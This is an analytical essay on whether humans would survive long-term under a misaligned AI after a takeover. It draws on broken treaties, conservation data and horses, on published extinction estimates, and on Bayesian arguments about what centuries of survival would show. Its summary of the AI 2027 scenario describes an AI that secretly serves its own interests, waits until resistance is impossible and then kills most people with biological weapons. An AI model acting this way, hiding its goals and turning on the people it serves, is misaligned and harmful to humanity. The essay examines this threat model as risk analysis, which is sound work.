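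In 1835, a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty that gave up all the nation's land in the East. The group represented fewer than 500 people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Map of the Cherokee Nation*. The Senate approved the treaty by a single vote, and Congress never took up an opposing petition with nearly 16,000 signatures. In 1838, 53 years after the Treaty of Hopewell placed the Cherokees under U.S. protection, the U.S. Army began forcing them west, and 4,000 to 5,000 of them died.

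Assadi regards the removal as a mistake even from the American point of view. He thinks Thomas Jefferson's policy of trading farming tools and training for land was working until Jackson broke the government's promises. In his account, other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars with them got worse. An AI that calculated more carefully might not make the same mistake.

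But Jackson's policy was less of a break with the past than this suggests. The federal government had agreed in 1802 to end the Cherokees' title to land in Georgia, and Jefferson had proposed moving the eastern tribes beyond the Mississippi. The gains and losses also went to different people. Georgia distributed Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, while soldiers and settlers elsewhere fought the later wars. A single AI would bear all the consequences of breaking a promise, but in a society of many AIs, some might gain by breaking a promise and leave the others to deal with the results.

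In a later treaty, made in 1867, the United States set aside a reservation for the Kiowa and Comanche, which the Apache soon shared, and agreed that the tribes could not give up any of it unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. In 1892, government commissioners collected 456 signatures for a deal that would open about 2.15 million acres to settlers for $2 million, or less than a dollar an acre.

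A government agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures enough. A payment roll from the following year listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the deal 23 signatures short. The tribes protested that interpreters had lied to them about the terms. Congress put the deal into effect in 1900 anyway, with changes it never submitted to the tribes.

In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to intervene in the loss of a tribal reservation, which it described as "a mere change in the form of investment". It held that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe, and that courts must presume Congress had acted in good faith. It also reasoned that because the tribes were weak and dependent, the government had a duty to protect them and therefore the power to manage their property.

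The safeguard failed after 33 years because the government chose who counted the signatures, and then decided that it didn't need signatures at all. An AI responsible for humans could reason similarly. It might decide that moving them from Earth into a habitat was good management of their interests, and see no reason to ask them.

### The reservation that nobody abolished

The U.S. government broke several of its treaty promises to the Creek Nation. In the early 1830s, the Creeks gave up their remaining land east of the Mississippi in return for a "permanent home" in what is now Oklahoma. The government bought back part of that land in 1866 for 30 cents an acre, later pressed the Creeks to divide the rest into private lots, and abolished their courts. Many owners sold their lots to outsiders. After Oklahoma became a state, it prosecuted Creeks in its own courts.

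In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law, 187 years after the treaty that fixed its borders. Only Congress can end a reservation, and it had never clearly said that it was ending this one.

Chief Justice Roberts (2020), dissenting in *McGirt v. Oklahoma*, objected that for a century nobody had questioned that the land was no longer a reservation. He warned that the ruling's reasoning also applied to the rest of the eastern half of Oklahoma, where other tribes had similar claims. The eastern half had 1.8 million people, of whom at most 15% were Native American.

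The case decided which courts could try Native Americans for serious crimes, but it didn't give the Creeks their land back, so the surviving protection was much narrower than the original promise. It was also insecure. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Court let the state prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations, again by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had been in the majority in 2020, had died, and her successor voted with the state.

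The Creek reservation lasted partly because ending it required an explicit act of Congress. But legislators could take away most of its value to the Creeks without voting to abolish it. An AI that had to repeal its protection of humans explicitly might keep it longer, but could still let their conditions get worse.

Stronger parties sometimes return to promises they have broken. In the later twentieth century, the Supreme Court revived the principle it had stated in Worcester v. Georgia, and tribes have since used it against state interference. The Cherokees could benefit because they had survived removal and rebuilt their government in the West. If an AI broke its promise to spare humans and later changed its mind, there might be nobody left to benefit.

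### Conquerors who needed the people they conquered

Assadi argues that stronger parties rarely take everything from weaker ones, even without a treaty. After Spain conquered Mexico, members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. In the AXRP interview, he tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their farms into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

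Filan answers that conquest has often led to slavery, and gives the Romans as an example. Assadi doubts that even the Romans typically enslaved most of the people they conquered. Whoever is right about Rome, the conquerors in Assadi's examples had a use for the people they spared. The Mongols wanted taxes, and Assadi says the Spanish kept Aztec nobles because it made the country easier to run. An AI that had replaced human work would have no such use for people, which weakens the comparison.

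One of his examples also shows that an arrangement with one ruler may not protect the weaker party from the next. The royal house of Hyderabad had an arrangement with the British and kept its position for as long as they ruled India. Britain left in 1947, and the new Indian government took over Hyderabad by force the following year.

Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case of total dispossession. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. He says its small population gradually lost many technologies, perhaps including the ability to make fire, although that is disputed. British settlers arrived in 1803. After years of scattered killings on both sides, the colonial government moved most of the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island. Only 47 were still alive when it closed the settlement in 1847.

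(Assadi calls the Tasmanians basically extinct, apart from a small population descended from seal hunters and Tasmanian women. Thousands of Tasmanians today identify as Aboriginal and reject that description.)

Assadi sees two differences between this case and the situation humans would face. The gap in technology was enormous, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan points out that the gap between humans and AIs would presumably become that large too. Assadi agrees, but expects humans and AIs to have shared a property system for a long time by then. Like the rest of his case for property rights, this answer depends on AIs gaining power gradually. He thinks the danger is greatest when a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appears suddenly.

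He also says the British had nobody to negotiate with because the Tasmanians had no central authority, but this is doubtful. In the early 1830s, the government sent George Augustus Robinson to talk to the surviving bands, and some historians believe the bands stopped fighting in return for promises that the government later broke. If so, the Tasmanians could make a deal but had no way to enforce it.

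### Parks, horses and an island

Wildlife can't negotiate, so its protection depends entirely on people. The most complete count of how often governments cut back that protection is *The Uncertain Future of Protected Lands and Waters* (2019), by Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues. It documents 3,749 cases between 1892 and 2018 in which governments shrank a protected area, weakened its rules or abolished it. These decisions, in 73 countries, removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Spain, and weakened the rules across another 1.66 million.

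Of the changes governments made, 78% came after 2000, though this may partly reflect better records and a larger number of parks. About 62% were connected with industrial-scale development and resource extraction, such as mining or drilling for oil. This fits the argument from cost, because officials could value forests as much as before and still make these changes once the land became more valuable for something else.

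Most protected land has stayed protected. Governments protect more than 20 million square kilometres of land, and they have removed protection from only a small share of it. But the oldest national parks are only about 150 years old, and many parks are in places that nobody badly wanted to farm or build on. Governments have also weakened protection without removing it, and this has affected about three times as much area as removal has.

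Working horses lost their protection when they stopped being useful. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work. The population shrank by nearly 5% a year because owners sent old animals to slaughter and bred fewer new ones, though nobody planned to get rid of them. At that rate, a population of 8 billion would disappear in less than 500 years.

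Human numbers would fall as horse numbers did only if an AI controlled births or stopped providing what people needed to raise children. Farmers decided whether horses bred, but people might go on having children even if an AI had no use for them. An AI that left people alone with enough land and sunlight would therefore be less dangerous to them than farmers who bought tractors were to their horses.

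The horse population later recovered to several million because people enjoyed riding, racing and keeping horses. But they mostly wanted different kinds of horses from those that had pulled ploughs, and some heavy working breeds nearly died out. An AI that lost its practical reasons for keeping humans might also keep only the kinds of humans it liked.

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is a more hopeful case. India claims the island but doesn't govern its people. They probably number between 50 and 200, and they often attack visitors with arrows. A 1956 regulation protects them, and India bans outsiders from approaching. Officials used to visit with coconuts and other gifts but stopped in the 1990s. When islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, India didn't punish them.

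The islanders provide nothing that India needs, so this restraint doesn't depend on trade. One reason for it is the danger of disease. In 1880, a British officer took six islanders away, and two died of illness before he sent the others back. India has also seen how badly contact harmed other peoples in the same group of islands.

But India gives up little by leaving North Sentinel alone, since the island is small and has no harbour. Great Nicobar, farther south, is a better test because it lies near a major shipping route. It is home to the Shompen, who also have little contact with outsiders. The Indian government has been much less willing to leave people alone there, where the land is more valuable. In 2022, it approved a large port, an airport and a new town on the island. It says the project won't displace the Shompen, but critics fear that disease and the loss of forest could destroy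 them.

### Do unequal species usually coexist?

A more optimistic argument is based on relations between species. Humans are far more powerful than bees, jellyfish and plankton, but haven't tried to wipe out any of them. Animals with conflicting interests also often find ways to coexist. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves also catch rodents more easily near the monkeys.

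Stronger parties sometimes spare weaker ones even when they don't benefit from them. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. They get nothing from most jellyfish, but leave them alone because it's easier to swim somewhere else than to kill them all, and they hardly think about plankton. More power wouldn't necessarily make humans more dangerous to these species, since a machine that could kill every jellyfish might also make it easier to protect swimmers from the few that came close. An AI might likewise find it easier to avoid or ignore humans than to kill them.

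This is a fair reply to the claim that a stronger species always destroys a weaker one. But avoidance works only while there is somewhere else to go, as when a swimmer who meets a jellyfish moves to another beach. An AI that wanted the whole surface of the Earth could not get it by avoiding people.

Indifference depends on similar luck. Those who expect it to protect humans accept that people have destroyed many rainforest species unintentionally, because they wanted the land. Plankton are safer largely because nobody wants to build cities in the middle of the ocean. If an AI needed the matter or energy that humans lived on, humans would be more like the rainforest species, however little the AI thought about them.

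Counting species also makes coexistence look more common than it was. Most species have never competed with humans for anything important, and the ones that competed and lost are no longer there to count. According to the argument, bees in 10,000 BC would have worried too much if they had worried about the rise of humans. But giant ground sloths would have had good reason to worry, because they died out on the American mainland around that time, and human hunters probably contributed.

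### What the comparisons leave out

The cases here are not a random sample. Treaties that reach the Supreme Court are usually ones that somebody has tried to break, while arrangements that nobody challenges attract less attention. The opposite bias exists too, because a group that was wiped out early may have left no treaty, lawsuit or written account.

Dividing the number of protections that ended by the total years that protections lasted gives a rough hazard rate, or yearly risk of ending, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a protection and as its end.

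| Cases included | Protections that ended | Total years of protection | Implied risk per year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee, Kiowa and Comanche, and Creek, counting the Creek reservation as intact in 2020 | 2 | 273 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| The same, plus North Sentinel Island from 1956 to 2026 | 2 | 343 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| The three treaties, counting the Creek promise as broken when the reservation shrank in 1866 | 3 | 119 | 2.5% | practically zero |

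One decision about how to count the Creek reservation more than triples the estimated yearly risk. The table also assumes that the risk never changes, and three or four cases are too few to test that. Still, even the most favourable count gives protections of this kind little chance of lasting a thousand years. Humans under an AI would do much better only if the AI differed from these governments in ways that made it safer.

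Human protectors could imagine themselves in the place of the people they ruled, and thousands of Americans and Indians cared enough about those people to campaign for them. A misaligned AI would certainly differ from human protectors and might have no such sympathy, so the historical record could make its protection of humans look safer than it would be.

But people also share feelings that make them cruel. Assadi thinks Jackson's hostility towards Native Americans helped cause a policy that harmed the United States itself. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no racial hatred and no wish for its own people to own a particular valley. Filan wonders whether teaching AIs about human values could make them more likely to hate humans in particular, since an AI with random goals would rarely think about people. Assadi finds this plausible but doesn't believe it.

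The weaker groups in these cases also had outside help. The Creeks could go to court, Worcester's supporters could embarrass Georgia, and conservationists can vote against politicians who shrink a park. Courts and public opinion often failed, but they offered some chance of delaying or reversing a decision. Humans after a takeover would have no such help unless the AIs provided it, so the record is too optimistic a guide to what would happen to humans.

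Human rulers die or lose office, and their successors have both ended protections and restored them. Jackson's election worsened the Cherokees' position, but later judges revived a principle he had refused to enforce. If an AI locked in its goals, humans could no longer get a worse ruler or a better one.

No human government has had goals that stable, so the historical record can't rule out that an AI that sincerely wanted humans to survive would keep its word far longer than any government in these cases did. But some parks and most working horses lost their protection without anyone's goals having to change.

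## Published estimates, and what survival so far would show

Several people have estimated how many humans an AI takeover would kill. Their figures cover the takeover itself and, at most, the next three centuries. None estimates the chance that humans would still be alive after a million years. People living under an AI would have one more piece of evidence, the number of years it had already spared them. Depending on the circumstances, a long period without killing can be strong evidence that the AI will keep sparing them, or no evidence at all.

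### Greenblatt's estimate

The most detailed estimate is in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research. He puts the chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over at about 25%. Averaging over all the ways a takeover could go, he expects about half of the people now alive to die.

Most of the extinction risk comes from AIs building industry so fast that they make Earth unlivable. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight reason to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight reason isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing each other. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight reason exists and is enough. After also allowing for AIs that care a lot about humans, which he considers 30% likely, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone.

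He adds a 4% chance of extinction because AIs actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and a 5% chance that the fight for power kills everyone. The total is 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so across all cases the expected death toll is about half of all people.

In comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt later raised his estimates to about 35% for more than half of humanity dying and about 25% for something like extinction. These figures seem to cover only industrial expansion, for which he had earlier given 25% for a large share of humanity dying and 15% for extinction. If his other estimates stayed the same, his overall estimate for extinction would rise to nearly a third.

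He also gave separate figures for two reasons to spare humans. He put the chance that AIs care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on human survival at 35%. He put the chance that trade would make it worth their while at 75%, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody pays more for something else. If the two were independent and every AI responded to payment, AIs would have at least one of these reasons about 84% of the time. In 58% of those cases, payment would be the only one. More than half of the hopeful futures would then depend on the AIs continuing to expect payment. (Greenblatt accepts that the two chances are correlated, so this is only a rough guide.)

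Other readers were less hopeful. One critic put the chance that trade would save people from something like death at no more than 50%, and said they would have gone below 1% if they had not doubted their own reasoning. They put the chance of AIs being kind at no more than 25%. A reader of Redwood Research's own copy put the chance of AIs having any of these reasons at no more than 10–15%.

Greenblatt counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years, so an AI that kept humanity alive for 300 years and killed everyone the year after would count as having spared humanity. His estimate that half of people would die leaves out anyone born later.

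Greenblatt's 25% is therefore consistent with very different long-term outcomes. If all the danger comes in the first few years, humans have a 75% chance of surviving the AI indefinitely. If the danger is the same every year and continues after year 300, their chance of survival falls to 38% after 1,000 years and practically zero after a million. The causes he worries about most would act early, which favours the first possibility, but he doesn't estimate the risk after year 300.

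One commenter did separate the two periods, but gave no numbers. They thought it fairly likely that, over the next 500 years or more, far fewer humans would live than otherwise would have, and much less likely that everyone would die suddenly within a century.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and regretted that LessWrong featured them instead of something better. He also thinks moderate disagreements about the figures shouldn't change what anyone does, because a takeover would be very bad even if most people survived.

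### Other estimates

Levin, who replied to Greenblatt on LessWrong in 2026, expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Without assuming a takeover, Levin gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of humanity and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and cases where a tiny number of people survive in something like a zoo. If an AI does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

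Levin mainly argues that people wouldn't let an AI boil the oceans without fighting back, and that they would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail suddenly, as when hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them. Plane accidents show a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

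If Levin is right, few AIs would kill billions of people and then tolerate the rest for long. But Levin also expects some AIs to act irrationally, perhaps killing everyone after a discovery in physics upset their understanding of the world. That could happen long after takeover. Levin's 29% combines extinction with survival in a zoo, so we can't tell from it how often an AI would spare anyone.

Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at 50%, which is closer to Greenblatt's view, but he doesn't say over what period. He hasn't tried to make the figure precise, because he would find the risk unacceptable at either 10% or 90%.

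Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die, and they regard the right kind of care as a narrow target. They give no probability in their answer about AIs caring a little on If Anyone Builds It.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes: 25% chance of extinction, half of people now alive die on average | Takeover | 300 years for extinction |
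| Greenblatt, in the comments: 25% chance of something like extinction, apparently from industrial expansion alone | Takeover | Not restated |
| Levin: 89% of people die on average | Takeover | Not stated |
| Christiano: 50% chance that billions die | Takeover | Not stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It: everyone probably dies, no figure | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods | Not stated |

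These estimates are individual judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. The people who made them have also read and responded to each other's work, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

### A scenario in which the sparing ends

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, an AI spares humans for a time and then kills them.

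By the end of 2027, humans have probably lost their last real chance to control AI. In 2029, American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor that has no rival and secretly serves the AIs' own interests. Most people live in luxury on a universal basic income and no longer need to work. Everyone knows the AIs could overpower them, but people trust the AIs more with each quiet week.

By early 2030, the AI's factories have filled their designated zones and large parts of the ocean, so the only place left to expand is land that humans control. The AI easily gets permission to build there and works around people for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030, it kills most people within hours using biological weapons, sends drones after the survivors and stores scans of the victims' brains.

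In the story, the AI's situation changed between 2029 and 2030, but there is no sign that it stopped caring about humans, since the AIs that designed it had never cared. At first, the robot economy depended on supplies from the human economy, and people could still have resisted. Later, nobody could stop the robot economy, which could supply itself and had run out of unused land.

The AI had waited because it cared more about winning reliably than about winning quickly. In a note on one of its predecessors, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain that an AI that started settling space a few years later would lose only a tiny part of what it could reach, while humans with nuclear weapons might stop it for good. Here patience lets the AI wait for years before it attacks, although patience is usually a hopeful sign in arguments about how much an AI would lose by sparing humans.

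The AI in the scenario could have taken the land without killing anyone. Greenblatt estimates that moving people into shelters would delay an AI by about a month, so the ending requires an AI that doesn't care enough about humans to accept that delay. The scenario describes this as uncertain and calls it quite plausible that such an AI would care about humans to some extent. Greenblatt also thinks the AIs in the story would probably have been capable of acausal trade before they killed anyone, which might have given them a reason to spare people.

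The authors offer the scenario as one of many possible futures. It doesn't tell us how likely this ending is, but it does show how an AI could go from keeping humans in comfort to killing them without any change of heart. (They note that "arguably" only a few people die, because the AI keeps the brain scans for study or revival.)

### What a quiet century would show

Time without disaster can be good evidence of safety, even though the people in the scenario were wrong to trust the AI. Suppose an arrangement is equally likely to be permanent or to have a 1% chance of ending each year. Imagine 2,000 worlds, half with each kind of arrangement. After a century, all 1,000 permanent arrangements still hold, and so do about 366 of the others. A person in one of the surviving worlds has a 73% chance of living under a permanent arrangement. After five centuries, only about seven of the others still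 hold, and the chance is over 99%.

The result depends on how likely permanent sparing seemed at the start. Someone who initially gave it a 1% chance would raise that to 3% after a century of survival and 61% after five centuries, and would need about 1,000 years to pass 99%.

What survival so far shows depends even more on which hazard rates people compare. If they compare 1% a year with 0.001% instead of with zero, a quiet century still makes the lower rate 73% likely. But even at that rate, an arrangement has almost no chance of lasting a million years. Five quiet centuries can nearly rule out a rate of 1% a year, but they can hardly distinguish 0.001% from zero. Doing that would take something like 100,000 years.

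### Why Laplace's rule gives a different answer

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen again after it has happened every time so far. Applied to human survival, it assumes that the yearly chance of survival is constant but unknown, and that every value between 0% and 100% is equally likely before any years have passed. After humans have survived n years, the chance of surviving one more is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After a century, that is 101/102, or about 99%.

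After n years of survival, the rule puts the chance of surviving m more at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a century, the chance of surviving another million years is 101/1,000,101, or about 1 in 10,000. People would have to survive a million years before the rule gave them an even chance of surviving a million more.

In the earlier example, the same quiet century raised the probability of permanence from 50% to 73%. Laplace's rule gives a different answer because it treats all possible survival rates as equally likely at the start. The probability that the rate is exactly 100% is therefore zero, and no amount of survival can raise it.

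Statisticians worked on this problem in the early twentieth century. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys with the idea of giving a general law its own probability from the start. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed spreading the remaining probability over all the other possibilities. If people start with a 50% chance that the AI will always spare them and spread the other 50% as Laplace would, a century of being spared raises that chance to 99%.

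| What people believe at the start | Chance of another million years after a quiet century |
|---|---|
| Even chance of permanence or a 1% hazard rate | 73% |
| Even chance of a 0.001% or a 1% hazard rate | 0.003% |
| Every constant rate of survival is equally likely (Laplace) | 0.01% |
| Even chance of permanence or Laplace's assumption (Haldane) | 99% |

All four rows use the same century of evidence. The 99% in the last row is less impressive than it looks because Laplace's assumption gives a lot of weight to arrangements that would fail within a few years. A quiet century easily rules those out, but it doesn't make a danger of 0.001% a year any less likely.

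Haldane's approach also changes how quickly people's fear should fade. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), after n cases without an exception, the chance that the next case is one falls roughly as 1/n² instead of 1/n. After a century without disaster, the chance of disaster in the next year is about 1 in 10,400, compared with 1 in 102 under Laplace's rule. Only the faster decline leaves humans a chance of surviving forever. Eubanks works out a similar case, in which the danger over all future time is about 1.64 times the danger in the first year.

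These falling risks are people's estimates, and the AI itself may be no safer. If the real hazard rate is 1% a year, it stays at 1% however confident people become.

Another rule of thumb, Lindy's law, holds that the longer something like a technology has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies it to signals from alien technology, treating expected remaining lifetime as proportional to current age. If the expected remaining lifetime of a century-old arrangement is another century, its chance of lasting another million years is about 1 in 100 million. Even if the expected remaining lifetime were a thousand times the current age, the chance would be slightly below Laplace's 1 in 10,000.

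If an AI reconsiders its policy only when it builds a successor, a century with one successor tests that policy once, and Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds chance that humans will also be spared after the next succession. A century with 1,000 successors would be much stronger evidence. In *AI 2027*, the AIs think about 200 times as fast as humans, so a century in which they spared humans could give them 20,000 years' worth of time to reconsider.

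### When quiet years show nothing

All these calculations assume that a dangerous arrangement could have failed during the years people survived. Suppose instead that the AI is equally likely to spare humans forever or to kill them once it needs the Sun, as in the example of an AI that values a star above human survival. Both kinds of AI would behave identically before that point, so the chance that the arrangement is permanent would be 50% at takeover and still 50% a million years later if the AI did not yet need the Sun.

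The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar point with a chicken. A man feeds it every day, so it comes to expect food whenever it sees him, until the day he wrings its neck. After 100 days of food, Laplace's rule would give the chicken a 99% chance of being fed the next day. But the man is feeding it because he plans to eat it, and every meal brings it closer to the size he wants, so a long run of meals is a sign of danger.

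Knowing why the man feeds it would help the chicken predict whether he will continue, in a way that counting meals can't. Laplace recognised the same limit in his best-known example. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the Sun would rise the next day, and added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood what made it rise. People under an AI would likewise learn more from knowing why it spared them than from counting the years they had survived. If it spared them because they were useful, for example, they could watch how fast machines were replacing them.

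An AI that is waiting for a safe moment to attack would look just as peaceful as one that will never attack. The lack of harm so far therefore doesn't show which kind of AI it is, though in *AI 2027* people who still warn about the AI are told that nothing bad has happened yet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way.

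People would learn much more about the AI from a sacrifice, such as the early delay to its expansion, than from a quiet year. Suppose an AI that cares enough about humans always gives up a star for them, while one that doesn't does so only 10% of the time. If people initially thought there was a 50% chance that the AI cared enough, seeing it give up the star would raise that to 91%. It would take about 230 quiet years to get equally strong evidence that an arrangement has a hazard rate of zero rather than 1% a year.

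### Only survivors can look back

Only survivors can look back at how an AI has treated humanity, so no one will ever find extinction in their own history. If 1,000 worlds each had a 1% chance of extinction every year, people would still be alive in about seven of them after 500 years. Having seen no extinction in that time, they would use Laplace's rule to estimate the next year's risk at about 0.2%, a fifth of the true risk. No one would be left in the other 993 worlds to report the extinctions that could correct this estimate.

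Survival can be evidence of safety, although some people deny this because nobody could have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie answered this kind of argument with a story about a prisoner facing a firing squad whose marksmen all miss. The prisoner couldn't have noticed any other result, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, most survivors in the earlier example are safe, since about 1,000 of the 1,007 worlds that survive after 500 years have permanent arrangements.

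However, that result assumes that half of the 2,000 worlds were safe to begin with, and survivors can't check this from their own history. Even if no arrangement were permanent, the people still alive would have the same kind of record and could do the same calculation. Their starting estimate would have to come from somewhere else, such as an understanding of how the AI works.

Harm that stops short of extinction is easier to learn from because it leaves survivors. If an AI had let three of ten human settlements die out, people in the other seven could find out why. But settlements that share one AI's policy might all die at once.
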